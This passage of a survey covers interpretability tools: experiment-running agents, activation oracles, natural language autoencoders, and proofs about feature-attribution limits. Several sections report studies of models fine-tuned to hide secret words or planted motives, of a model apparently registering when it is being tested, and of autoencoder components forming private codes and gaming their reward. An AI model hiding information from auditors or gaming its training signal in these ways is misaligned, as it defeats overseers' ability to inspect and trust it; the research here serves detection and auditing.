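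Agents often missed small irregularities. The random interval in a numeric function was typically 5 to 20 units long in a range of 256, so an agent that tested every 50 units would probably skip over it. Agents would have the same difficulty with a model that treats one small group of applicants differently.

For concepts, GPT-4 did much worse when it chose its own inputs than when it was given ten fixed examples. It tended to start with simple words such as "apple" and "dog", which produce no response from a function that responds only to arachnids or *The New York Times*. The comparison is somewhat unfair because people had chosen two of the ten examples to fit the concept, which gave away part of the answer. But it shows that an agent can't refine a hypothesis until it finds an input that produces a response. For relations, GPT-4 did better with examples followed by experiments than with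 either alone.

Llama-2, one of the weaker agents, often made up a function's output instead of running the function. Its descriptions of strings, concepts and relations were mostly little better than chance.

### MAIA

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes MAIA, a system that investigates vision models and is built on a version of GPT-4 that can process images. MAIA writes short programs that combine several tools. One finds the 15 images in a large collection that most activate a neuron, another generates images from a written prompt, and a third edits an existing image. With these, MAIA can add antelope horns to a picture of a horse, or compare a bow tie on a pet with a bow tie on a child, and measure how the neuron responds. Such edits could also reveal a rule about the whole image, such as the sepia rule that LIME misses.

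Rott Shaham and colleagues used MAIA to describe neurons, make a classifier less sensitive to misleading features and find images that a classifier is likely to get wrong. MAIA described 100 neurons in each of three vision models, and human experts described a quarter of those neurons with the same tools. GPT-4 then turned each description into prompts for images that should or should not activate the neuron. MAIA's descriptions predicted the activations better than those of MILAN, an earlier system that labels a fixed set of images, and often about as well as the experts' did.

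The same held for 85 artificial neurons with known answers. Some of these respond to one thing only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash, just as the guarantor counts only with steady income.

The test is better at ranking descriptions than at showing whether any of them is complete. All the test images come from the competing descriptions, so if a neuron also responds to something that none of them mentions, no image will reveal it.

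Rott Shaham and colleagues say MAIA still needed human guidance to avoid confirmation bias and conclusions from small samples. They tried to reduce the bias by letting MAIA send a set of images to a fresh copy of GPT-4, which described what the images had in common. The copy had no record of the earlier experiments, so it couldn't read MAIA's hypothesis into the images. But MAIA still chose which images to make, so this doesn't stop it from testing only cases that its hypothesis predicts will succeed.

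### Agents that explain circuits

By 2026, researchers were giving agents harder things to explain, including circuits, the groups of components inside a model that together carry out a task. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 84 circuits with 163 components. The circuits belong to small networks trained to follow known programs, such as one that tracks what fraction of the letters so far are "x". The agent is told which components matter and shown a few inputs and outputs, and has to work out what each component does and what the whole circuit is for.

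HyVE makes the agent follow a loop in which it observes a component, states a hypothesis, plans a test that could refute it and runs the test, with up to three hypotheses per component. To test a hypothesis, the agent intervenes inside the network. For example, if a component is supposed to detect the letter "x", the agent can replace the component's activation on an "x" with its activation on another letter and check whether the output changes as if the letter had changed.

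| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen-3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components given the right type | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Tasks described correctly | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Quality of test plans (0 to 2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The result in the first row is less impressive than it looks, because there were only five types and 72 of the 163 components were of the same type. Always giving that answer would score 44%. The best agent scored 0.59 out of 1 on a more demanding measure, the quality of the written description of each component.

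Khan and colleagues found that the three stronger models almost always formed hypotheses that fitted their observations, and that failures came later, in testing. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but nearly half of its code crashed. Claude's code usually ran, but its tests more often left part of the hypothesis unchecked. The ratings of hypotheses and test plans cover only 17 components, and a hypothesis can fit the observations and still be false. Removing the testing stage supports their diagnosis more directly. It lowered the share of tasks described correctly from 83% to 69% for Gemini and from 75% to 65% for Claude, but only from 63% to 60% for GPT-5.4, whose tests had often failed to run.

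Khan and colleagues then tried the agents on a circuit that adds three numbers in an ordinary language model, Llama-3-8B. Claude correctly described eight of the circuit's ten components, and GPT-5.4 described six. Gemini, which had been best at describing the tasks in the small networks, got one right and seven wrong. It often mistook a signal that accompanied the answer for a cause of it. One circuit is too few to rank the models, but the reversal suggests results on small artificial networks may not carry over to ordinary ones.

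### Does experimenting help?

Letting an agent choose its own experiments may not improve its conclusions. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it six circuits that human researchers had already explained. The agent made about 14 tool calls per component. They also gave the same model a fixed set of experimental results and had it write its descriptions in one pass. Both methods produced descriptions that matched the published ones about equally often.

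Scoring an agent by comparing its descriptions with published ones gives it no credit for finding errors in the published ones. For example, earlier work had described one component as attending to the previous word, but in 150 new texts that word received the most attention only 42% of the time. Haklay and colleagues therefore tried a measure that doesn't need human answers. If two components do the same job, swapping their parameters should hardly change the model's output. By this measure, the agent's groupings of components were better than random but, on average, less coherent than the experts' on all five tasks tested.

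Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, report a clearer benefit from experimenting. Their agent describes latents, which are patterns in a model's activations that a separate network has learned to pick out. For each hypothesis, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the latent and 12 similar prompts that should not. It then ranks the hypotheses on seven measures and revises them where they do worst. In one case, the agent changed a label about knowledge of technology and troubleshooting to one about informal French in discussions of technology, because the informal French was the main thing the first label had missed.

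A revised label ranked above the original for 64% of latents with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But the original was competing with up to four revisions. With four revisions and all five labels equally good, a revision would come first 80% of the time by chance. With GPT-4o mini, the original label came first more often than any single revision did. These percentages therefore don't show that revision usually helps, although it did in the French example.

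Language models can also be tested as explainers where exact answers are available. Gross and Spieker (2026) tested three language models this way in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*. They asked the models about systems that make a sequence of decisions, and calculated the correct answers mathematically. A reasoning model passed 85% of the tests and a mid-sized model 70%, while a model with 1 billion parameters did worse than random answers.

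### Describing a plausible model

A language model can use general knowledge of how models usually work to write a convincing description of a particular model without learning anything from it. Khan and colleagues saw this when they gave 31 of their circuits to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, without making it follow HyVE's steps. It intervened in the network in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in the other 4 it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the network. Even so, its task descriptions were correct exactly as often as HyVE's with the same underlying model. Checking only the final answers would not reveal that 16 of the 31 rested on no causal test.

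Memory can produce the same result. One of Haklay and colleagues' circuits completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". When they asked Claude about this circuit without letting it run experiments, it listed the individual components and their published roles. During its investigation, Claude had not mentioned recognising the circuit. For another circuit, which it did not seem to have memorised, it guessed an explanation close to the published one.

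Haklay and colleagues tested whether the agent used its evidence by mixing its experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Accuracy fell sharply once shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, so the agent was not relying on memory alone. Below that level accuracy hardly fell, either because the agent filled the gaps from memory or because enough of the real pattern remained.

A good guess is a useful place to start. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), models saw only a description of an odd behaviour, and in at least 60% of attempts their first three guesses included the cause that interpretability tools had found. Telling the right guess from the others is harder and requires tests that could prove the favourite wrong. An agent should also have to explain some models that behave in unusual ways, since a guess based on how models typically behave will fail on them.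 AuditBench, for example, uses language models with planted behaviours.

But running many tests costs money, and a model may have thousands of latents to describe. In *ANYBOTTLE*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) consider agents like MAIA too expensive for naming every latent, but affordable for the few dozen that a classifier needs. They still want a person to check the names. Even when a name is correct, the concept may be a poor basis for classification, because it may merely happen to accompany the right answer in the training data.

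The agent will not find a behaviour that depends on a secret phrase unless it tries that phrase, however many tests it runs. It would need a clue from another source, such as the target model's activations, which activation oracles are trained to describe in words.

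## A second AI that reads the model's internal states

A language model computes a new list of numbers for every token at each of its layers, and these activations can hold information that doesn't appear in the output. For example, a model that gives hints about a secret word presumably has some trace of the word in its activations. A second AI can search the activations for that trace.

The established tool for reading a model's internal states is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, fitted to labelled examples to predict one property, such as whether a text is in French. Each new property needs a new probe and new labels. Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders instead produce sentences about the activation.

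### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a copy of the target model, fine-tuned to accept activations as part of its input and answer questions about them. Pan and colleagues trained a model of this kind for a narrow task in 2024, and Karvonen, Chua and colleagues tried to train a general one in *Activation Oracles* (2025).

To use an oracle, a researcher runs the target model on a prompt and saves the activations from one layer. The oracle then receives a prompt such as "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", in which each of the first three question marks holds a place for one saved activation. After the oracle's second layer, the program adds each saved activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the matching place:

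h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖,

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. The formula rescales v to the length of h, so the oracle receives the direction of the saved activation but not its size. It then computes its answer in the usual way.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples of three kinds:

- **Questions about instructions.** The target model had instructions to behave in some way, such as talking like a pirate, and the oracle had to answer questions about them, sometimes from activations of the later conversation alone.
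- **Yes-or-no questions about a text**, such as whether a film review is positive or a statement is true. These came from seven existing datasets.
- **Predicting nearby text.** From the activations of 1 to 20 consecutive tokens, the oracle had to write up to 20 tokens that came before or after them. This task needs no labels, so any text can supply examples.

The training is cheap. An oracle for a model with 8 billion parameters took 10 hours of computing on one high-end chip.

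The main tests used models that other researchers had fine-tuned to hold information without revealing it. In one, based on the game Taboo, the target model gives hints about a secret word but never writes it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another, the target model follows an encoded instruction without mentioning it, and the oracle scored 59% against 52%. On three of four such tasks, the oracles did at least as well as the best earlier method of any kind. On the fourth, a method that needs only the model's outputs did better. It has the model continue a user's message that begins "The secret is".

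An oracle could answer many questions correctly by working out the original text from the activations and then responding as any reader of that text would. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about 100 invented people and gave the oracle activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name. When asked for details such as the person's favourite food, oracles for three open models were right about 14% of the time, and copies without the training were right about 5% of the time. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. So the oracles recover information that isn't in the text, but not much of it, since the fine-tuned open models were right over 80% of the time when asked directly.

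An oracle is also a black box, like the model it describes. It doesn't show how it reached its answer, so anyone who doubts the answer has to test it by some other means.

### Natural language autoencoders

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers. People can supply those for a text, but nobody has them for what a model is computing. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids the need for them by translating each activation into English and back. The method uses two copies of the target model. The verbaliser turns an activation h into a few short pieces of text, and the reconstructor receives only that text and produces an estimate of the activation, ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making ĥ close to h.

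Researchers report the quality of the match as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. It works like the R² used to test SPEX, with 1 for a perfect reconstruction. According to Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, the autoencoders for three Claude models score about 0.6 to 0.8. Each of them reads a single layer about two-thirds of the way through the network, so information at other depths may be missing.

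The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement: it writes several descriptions of an activation, and training makes those that lead to better reconstructions more likely. This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be readable English, or even to relate to the activation's meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both copies on Claude's summaries of the text that came before each activation. They also penalise the verbaliser for drifting away from the style of those summaries. These two additions are responsible for much of the output's resemblance to an explanation.

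*Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the method, gives an example in which Claude was partway through a rhyming couplet. The description of its activation mentioned "rabbit" before the model had written the second line. The researchers then changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, reconstructed an activation from each version and used the difference to adjust the model's own activation. Šekrst and Geld report that the model ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. This is good evidence that the activation affected the choice of rhyme, and it comes from the target model's behaviour rather than the reconstruction score.

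Anthropic already uses the method to audit models before releasing them. In a test where a motive had been planted in a model, auditors who used the method succeeded more often than those who didn't.

### Identifying an activation without explaining it

A good reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to recover the activation, but the text can still be false. Suppose a network computes our loan score, and one of its activations consists of two numbers, B and A × C. For an applicant with steady income, low debt and no guarantor, the activation is (1, 0). A verbaliser might describe this applicant as having low debt, a guarantor and no steady income. Two of those three claims are wrong, but the description gives the same activation, so the reconstruction is perfect and the true description would score no higher.

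The same gap exists for claims about what an activation does. Šekrst and Geld imagine a description claiming that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first claim is enough for the reconstructor, deleting the second, or replacing it with a claim that the model is guessing the reader's social class, does not change the reconstruction. They accept that wording about purpose can sometimes change it. But training then rewards the wording for moving ĥ closer to h, whether or not the claim is true.

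They contrast this with testing an explanation by intervention. Claude Haiku 3.5 answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Researchers had found an internal feature that seemed to represent Texas at an intermediate step. When they replaced it with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento", as they had predicted. The prediction would probably have failed if they had misunderstood the feature. "The Lone Star State" and "the state where Dallas is" might identify the same activation equally well, but only the second gives any idea of how the model got from Dallas to Austin.

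Some measurements fit this argument. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed individual claims about the input text from descriptions and checked how much worse the reconstruction became. It worsened most when they removed a true claim, less when they removed a false but related claim, and least when they removed a false and unrelated one. A score that rewards closeness would produce this order, though the trends were noisy and the test didn't cover claims about the model's reasoning. If false claims lowered the score enough, training should also have reduced them, but the rate of invented details stayed flat.

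*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a similar result from Chalnev. Descriptions from his decoder identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes classified the same activations better.

Anthropic advises looking for themes that recur across descriptions and confirming them by other methods. Šekrst and Geld reply that other methods are least available where people most want the tool, such as when looking for a hidden goal that nobody planted. Their example is whether Claude can tell when it is being tested. The descriptions suggested that it suspected a test on 26% of the problems in one coding benchmark, against less than 1% of real conversations. When researchers made test prompts more realistic, the measure changed as expected. This shows that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use, but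 that state might represent a belief about being tested or only register that a prompt looks artificial. I think the objection is correct, but it matters less to someone who just wants to know whether a model will behave the same in ordinary use as it does under test, since either kind of state could make its behaviour differ.

Šekrst and Geld want developers to report the two parts of a description separately, mark untested claims about purpose as hypotheses, and publish the error rate for claims that people can check. They also suggest a test that needs few resources, which is to edit a claim about purpose and reconstruct the activation again. If the reconstruction stays the same, the score never supported the claim. If it changes, the next step is to add the difference to the model's activation and check whether the model's behaviour changes as expected from the claim.

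That test seems better at exposing an unsupported claim than at confirming a supported one. In one experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in a description about even numbers and adjusted the model to match, and its answers changed. Šekrst and Geld point out that the adjustment may have worked like an extra instruction in the prompt, which would reveal little about what the model had believed before. A claim could pass their own test for the same reason.

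### How the readouts go wrong

The most obvious fault is invented detail. In Anthropic's example, a description attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a conversation that didn't contain it. Anyone can catch this kind of error by reading the conversation, but readers have no similar way to detect an invented detail about the model's reasoning.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) measured how much the reconstruction score depends on specific claims in a description. Dingeto took a publicly released autoencoder for the open model Qwen-2.5-7B, replaced one claim at a time with a false one, and reconstructed the activation again. The original descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). Of the 1,517 specific claims tested, only about 2% noticeably affected the score when replaced. Paraphrasing a description hardly affected the score, but hiding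 its content words ruined it, so the score mostly reflects the general subject of the text.

Some of the other 98% of claims may be true, because changing a true claim may also make no difference. Even when a topic was known to be present in the activation, the test detected it only 28% of the time. If it missed specific claims at the same rate, the real figure would be 7% or 8%, which is still low for a score that people might take as a sign that a description is accurate.

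*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) reports that Jakkli and colleagues tested activation oracles on safety tasks and found about half of their free-text answers too generic to check.

Torrielli and colleagues studied whether an oracle's confidence helps separate right answers from wrong ones. They used the Taboo task with 20 possible words and ran 6,000 trials per method on each of four oracles. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

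| Target model | Right word, free text | Right word, choosing from the 20 | AUROC, confidence the oracle states | AUROC, agreement among 20 free answers | AUROC, choosing from the 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

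An oracle's stated confidence is useless here for judging whether its answer is right. The Gemma-2-9B oracle gave its confidence as "100" almost every time but was right in 22% of trials. Asking the same question 20 times and counting how often the most common answer comes up works much better, but takes 20 times as much compute.

Giving the oracle a list of candidates and comparing their probabilities works best. Most wrong answers in free text were words such as "secret" or "password". On those same trials, the oracle picked the right word a third to a half of the time when given the list, so it had detected information that its free-text answers left out. But an auditor looking for an unknown hidden goal has no list of candidates.

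The choice of layer can matter as much as the choice of method. Torrielli and colleagues could compare layers because they already knew the secrets. On Qwen3.6-27B, accuracy was 6% with activations from halfway through the network and 41% with activations from three-quarters of the way through. On Gemma-2-9B, activations from a quarter of the way through worked best.

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that an oracle read a suspect model worse after training on that model's own activations. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B, each to hide one of five words, and trained an oracle on each copy. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a copy that hid a different word and 35% for those trained on a copy that hid the same word.

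A linear probe could still find the word in the oracle's activations, and undoing the fine-tuning in a band of its middle layers made the oracle more likely to output the word. One plausible explanation is that the word was present in every training example, whatever the question, so it never helped the oracle answer and the oracle learned to ignore it. The differences were smaller for copies trained to refuse requests for the word, and the experiment covered only five words and one base model. Still, the results are a good reason to compare several oracles before concluding that a model has no hidden information just because one oracle reports none.

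### Attempted repairs

Dingeto first looked for a way to repair the autoencoder itself. He built small models that read stories made by filling in a template, so he knew what was true in each story. In all five runs of ordinary training, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes, in which the reconstructor relied on wording that was false about the story, as if "guarantor" had come to mean low debt. Dingeto detected the codes by giving the same descriptions to a separately trained reconstructor. False wording mattered to the original reconstructor in 53% to 89% of cases but to the new one in only 8% to 23%, while true claims continued to matter.

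Rewarding the verbaliser for claims that affect the reconstruction didn't improve its results on the separate check of individual claims. Instead, it learned to raise the reward by merging and repackaging sentences. Training the target model to make its activations match their reconstructions was worse because it erased information that a probe had been able to read.

What worked was training the target model to keep chosen facts readable. Dingeto's method, RECAP, attaches simple linear predictors to one of the model's layers and minimises

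language-modelling loss + w × the predictors' loss,

where w sets how much the predictors count. In the story models, new autoencoders then stated the chosen facts correctly nearly every time, and the private codes disappeared. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, the share of stated words that were true rose from 6% to 44%.

A probe read the same content more reliably than the verbaliser, so Dingeto recommends using the probe to check the verbaliser's text. Given one true and one false claim, the probe favoured the true one 96% of the time, up from 82% without RECAP. It did almost as well when an adversary rewrote descriptions to include a lie while keeping the reconstruction score high, whereas a probe on the ordinary model did no better than chance.

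RECAP changes the model, so it is not strictly a post-hoc method and has more in common with Steerling's concept layer. Applying it to a finished model requires further training. It covers only facts chosen beforehand, and it gave the probe no advantage on other words. The effect fades within a few hundred steps if training continues without the predictors. The model may also store a fact in readable form without using it, and in Dingeto's experiments, replacing the activation barely changed the model's behaviour.

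In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) left the target model unchanged. After 500 rounds of normal training on Qwen3-8B, they added 50 in which Claude Opus 4.8 compared each description with the source text and with several possible continuations by the target model. The verbaliser gained reward for specific, correct claims and lost it for false ones. Its descriptions became substantially more accurate about the text. When they had used these rewards throughout training, the verbaliser made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vague. For instance, a description that had named a Korean language club at a particular university came to mention only an academic event "likely" in a "university setting".

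Claims the judge can't check don't affect the reward, and the judge's instructions list claims about the model's inner state as an example. A verbaliser can therefore become much more accurate about the text without being rewarded for accuracy about the model. This is worrying if readers trust the rest of what it says because it is accurate about the text.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to reconstruct the source text from the activation and another to answer questions from that text. A person can read the reconstructed text to see where an answer came from. Compared with the strongest alternative, this method recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the general meaning and up to 9.3 points more of the details. It seems less suited to finding a secret word that never appeared in the source text, because its first stage aims to recover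 that text.

### What longer training improves

Bazzani and Mossing, at Anthropic, also tested whether better reconstruction makes an autoencoder more useful to an auditor. One set of tests concerns facts about a writer that a model may pick up but can't report. They collected blog posts by authors in three age groups, prose from three periods between 1700 and 1920, and English essays by people with nine native languages, and removed any texts that gave the answer away. They then asked Qwen3-8B to name the attribute, using 32 wordings of the question, after it had read either the document itself or only the autoencoder's descriptions of Qwen3-8B's activations at four to eight random points in the document.

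For almost every wording, Qwen3-8B was more accurate with the descriptions than with the document. The small model's activations evidently contained clues about the writer that it didn't use when asked directly.

However, part of the improvement may come from the verbaliser's training. The verbaliser first learned to imitate descriptions written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger model, which could have taught it to notice and mention such traits. Training Qwen3-8B to describe documents in the same style, without access to activations, would show how much of the gain this explains. Bazzani and Mossing also found that Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B when both used the text alone, so an autoencoder could add little to a strong model's accuracy on this test.

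All the scores rose in the first 100 rounds of training. After that, some kept rising, including the score for finding a Taboo word, but two fell even as reconstruction kept improving. One was the score for naming the period of a piece of prose. The other measured whether the description mentioned a plausible way to solve a maths problem that Qwen3-8B had to answer without writing out any steps.

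Bazzani and Mossing suggest that longer training crowds out information that helps a reader but contributes little to the reconstruction. A verbaliser could even get a high score by copying out the source text. An experimental version that read activations from 12 consecutive tokens repeated an average of 11.2 tokens in a row from the source, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. Training an autoencoder until the reconstruction score stops rising may therefore make it a worse tool for some audits.

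Another test is closer to the question of why a model gave an answer. Qwen3-8B was given 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each correct option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. When it got the last question wrong, a judge had to decide from the description whether the misleading square had caused the error. To check the judge's verdict, Bazzani and Mossing removed the square and ran the model again. Scores on this test stopped improving after the first 100 rounds, and none of the changes to the method helped. Activations may contain little information about what a model would have done with a different prompt. Bazzani and Mossing note that *Would this change your answer?* found no benefit from autoencoders in predicting the effect of prompt edits.

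## What can be proved about the limits of attributions

Because an attribution follows from a formula, researchers can prove results about every method that meets certain conditions, whereas descriptions written by a second AI have to be tested one at a time. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that attributions from methods that are both complete and linear, which include SHAP and integrated gradients, do not necessarily help anyone predict how a model's output responds to a change in a feature.

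### One feature is enough

Suppose a lender's score is f(x) = x(1 − x), where x is the share of a credit limit that an applicant has used. The score is highest for someone who has used half the limit. The applicant whose score we want to explain has used all of it (x = 1), and the baseline is someone who has used none (x = 0). Both score 0. Because x is the only feature, completeness requires its attribution to be f(1) − f(0) = 0.

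The slope of f is 1 − 2x, which is −1 at x = 1, so paying back a little would raise this applicant's score. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that credit use doesn't matter to the score.

Other formulas show how little the attribution reveals about the slope:

| Model | Attribution (input 1, baseline 0) | Slope at the input |
|---|---|---|
| x(1 − x) | 0 | −1 |
| 0 for everyone | 0 | 0 |
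| x(x − 1) | 0 | +1 |
| 1 − x | −1 | −1 |
| (1 − x)(3x − 2) | +2 | −1 |

The first three models have the same attribution, but their outputs fall, stay level and rise. The first, fourth and fifth have the same slope, but their attributions are zero, negative and positive. Interactions between features can't cause these mismatches, because there is only one feature.

### The theorem

Let X be an input drawn from the baseline data, and let φⱼ be the attribution of feature j. Completeness then means that

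φ₁ + … + φ_d = f(x) − E[f(X)],

where E is the average over the baseline data. Linearity, in the narrower form, means that if f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), each φⱼ is what fⱼ would get alone.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's task as a hypothesis test. The user wants to decide between two claims about the model near x, such as "raising this feature raises the output" and "raising this feature lowers the output". They see only the attributions and may apply any rule to them, including one that involves chance. The rule's specificity is its probability of correctly accepting the first claim, in the worst case among all models for which that claim is true. Its sensitivity is the same for the second claim. The theorem is that

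specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Someone who ignores the attributions and flips a coin gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule can guarantee anything better than guessing.

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around x, and some of the baseline data must lie outside the range the user is asking about. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough that, whatever the model does inside that range, the class includes models that do the same there and continue outside it in straight-line pieces. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition because the functions they compute are made of such pieces.

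The proof generalises the table. For a model that uses only feature j, completeness and linearity give

φⱼ = f(xⱼ) − E[f(Xⱼ)].

Changing the model outside the range changes the average on the right but not the behaviour that the user is asking about. Changing the slope of a line outside the range can therefore give φⱼ any value. This means that one model can rise near x and another can fall, with φⱼ = 0 for both. If the user's rule returns "falls" with probability p when the attribution is 0, its specificity is at most 1 − p and its sensitivity is at most p.

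Liu and colleagues made an inference of this kind in a study of clinical trials. They took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the measured benefit of a treatment. The theorem as stated doesn't cover yes-or-no changes such as dropping a criterion, but the inference can fail for those too. Suppose a model has two features, and the first adds 10 points to a person's score when the second is absent and subtracts 10 when the second is present. For someone with both features, the first has a Shapley value of 0, although removing it would raise their score by 10.

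### How often this happens

A worst case might be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied the average case. They took models of the form axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn from a standard normal distribution, and compared the sign of the attribution at x = 1 with the sign of the slope there. The signs disagreed for between a quarter and a half of the models. The proof assumes that the baseline data average zero, though the stated result omits this condition. For example, if n = 2 and the baseline is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability, the attribution is 0.36a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. The signs disagree when a is between 0.5 and about 2.8, which happens 31% of the time.

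They then ran experiments on five tabular datasets, including one of credit applications, and three image datasets. For each dataset they trained ten small networks with different random seeds and picked 20 test cases. They asked whether raising a feature gave a higher output than lowering it, and whether the output varied unusually much as the feature moved. To find the right answers, they moved one feature at a time through 20 values, up to 10% of its range in either direction, and recorded the outputs.

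SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every experiment. On the tables, plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input) sometimes did much better. On the images, where each feature was a single pixel, every method was close to chance. Results were similar for ranges from 1% to 50%, so the methods failed on larger changes as well as tiny ones.

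Part of the failure on the first question comes from the experiment's rule that a higher attribution is evidence that raising the feature raises the output. This rule can be wrong even for a linear model. If a feature has a weight of 2 and its value is 3 below the baseline, the attribution is −6, yet raising the feature would raise the output. This may be why integrated gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with its average, since no input can be below the minimum.

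Bilodeau and colleagues chose this reading because others use attributions in the same way, so the result is good evidence against a common practice. A more careful user could divide the attribution by the distance from the baseline. This division would work for linear models, but it has no general guarantee because the theorem covers every way of reading the number.

### Asking the model directly

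For the applicant who has used the whole credit limit, one more run of the model is enough to show that lowering x from 1 to 0.99 raises the score from 0 to 0.0099.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a more general version. Suppose the output can change by at most L per unit of change in a feature. The user wants to know whether the output rises by at least ε somewhere in a range of width δ, or never rises at all. The test is to try n random points in the range and answer yes if the output is higher at any of them. It never gives a false alarm, and it finds a real rise with probability

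1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

An output that reaches ε can't drop back to its starting level within a distance of ε/L on either side, so the random points have a stretch of width 2ε/L to hit. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs find the rise 92% of the time.

Moving several features together takes far more runs, because the points have to land in the right stretch for every feature at once. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that ten features need roughly 20,000 runs, but they overlook peaks at the edge of the range, where only half of each stretch lies inside the range. In the worst case, one feature then needs 11 runs instead of five, and ten features need over 20 million. The user also has to know L, or at least a safe upper limit for it.

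This result is a proof, not a measured comparison with SHAP, but the experiments give some idea of how much computation each approach needs. On tabular data, each SHAP explanation combined 500 sampled sets of features with 100 reference cases, or up to 50,000 runs of the model. Finding the right answer by testing the model directly took 20 runs per feature. Someone who already knows what they want to ask about one feature would do better to run that test than to compute an attribution.

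### Rankings that change with retraining

A different problem arises when people rank features by importance and expect the ranking to hold up if the model is retrained. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that this can fail when features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated with each other. They define three properties:

- A ranking is **faithful** to a model if it puts feature j above feature k whenever j has the higher attribution in that model.
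- It is **stable** if it is the same for every model that training might produce.
- It is **complete** if it puts every pair of features in order. (This is unrelated to attributions adding up to the output.)

In the town described earlier, exactly the people with steady income (A) have a guarantor (C). The models 60A + 10B and 60C + 10B give every applicant in town the same score, but income matters most in the first and the guarantor in the second. A complete ranking has to put one of the two features higher, and a stable ranking has to put the same one higher for both models. If that feature is income, the ranking isn't faithful to the second model, where the guarantor has the higher attribution. If it is the guarantor, the ranking isn't faithful to the first. The same proof applies whenever training might produce two models whose attributions put a pair of features in opposite orders.

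The conclusion follows almost directly from the definitions, since one ranking can't match two models that disagree. It is more informative to know when equally good models disagree, and Caraker and colleagues address this with a symmetry argument. If two features are interchangeable in the data, swapping the two inputs in any model gives a new model that is just as accurate but has the two attributions exchanged. If the training procedure doesn't favour either feature, each ranks above the other half the time.

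Correlation alone isn't enough for this, because the features must also be about equally useful for predicting the outcome. In one set of simulations with a correlation of 0.7, the order stopped flipping once the features' true effects differed by 0.2, where the average effect was 1. For the same difference at a correlation of 0.9, two tables in the preprint contradict each other, with one giving a flip rate of 48% and the other 0%. In another simulation, correlated features changed order between models 16% to 19% of the time, well below 50%.

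*Signal or noise?* provides separate evidence that good models can have different attributions. The study compared networks that classify electrocardiograms, trained on the same data with different random seeds. All of them performed well, but the correlation between their attribution maps averaged only 0.52. The study wasn't about collinearity, so other differences between the networks may be responsible.

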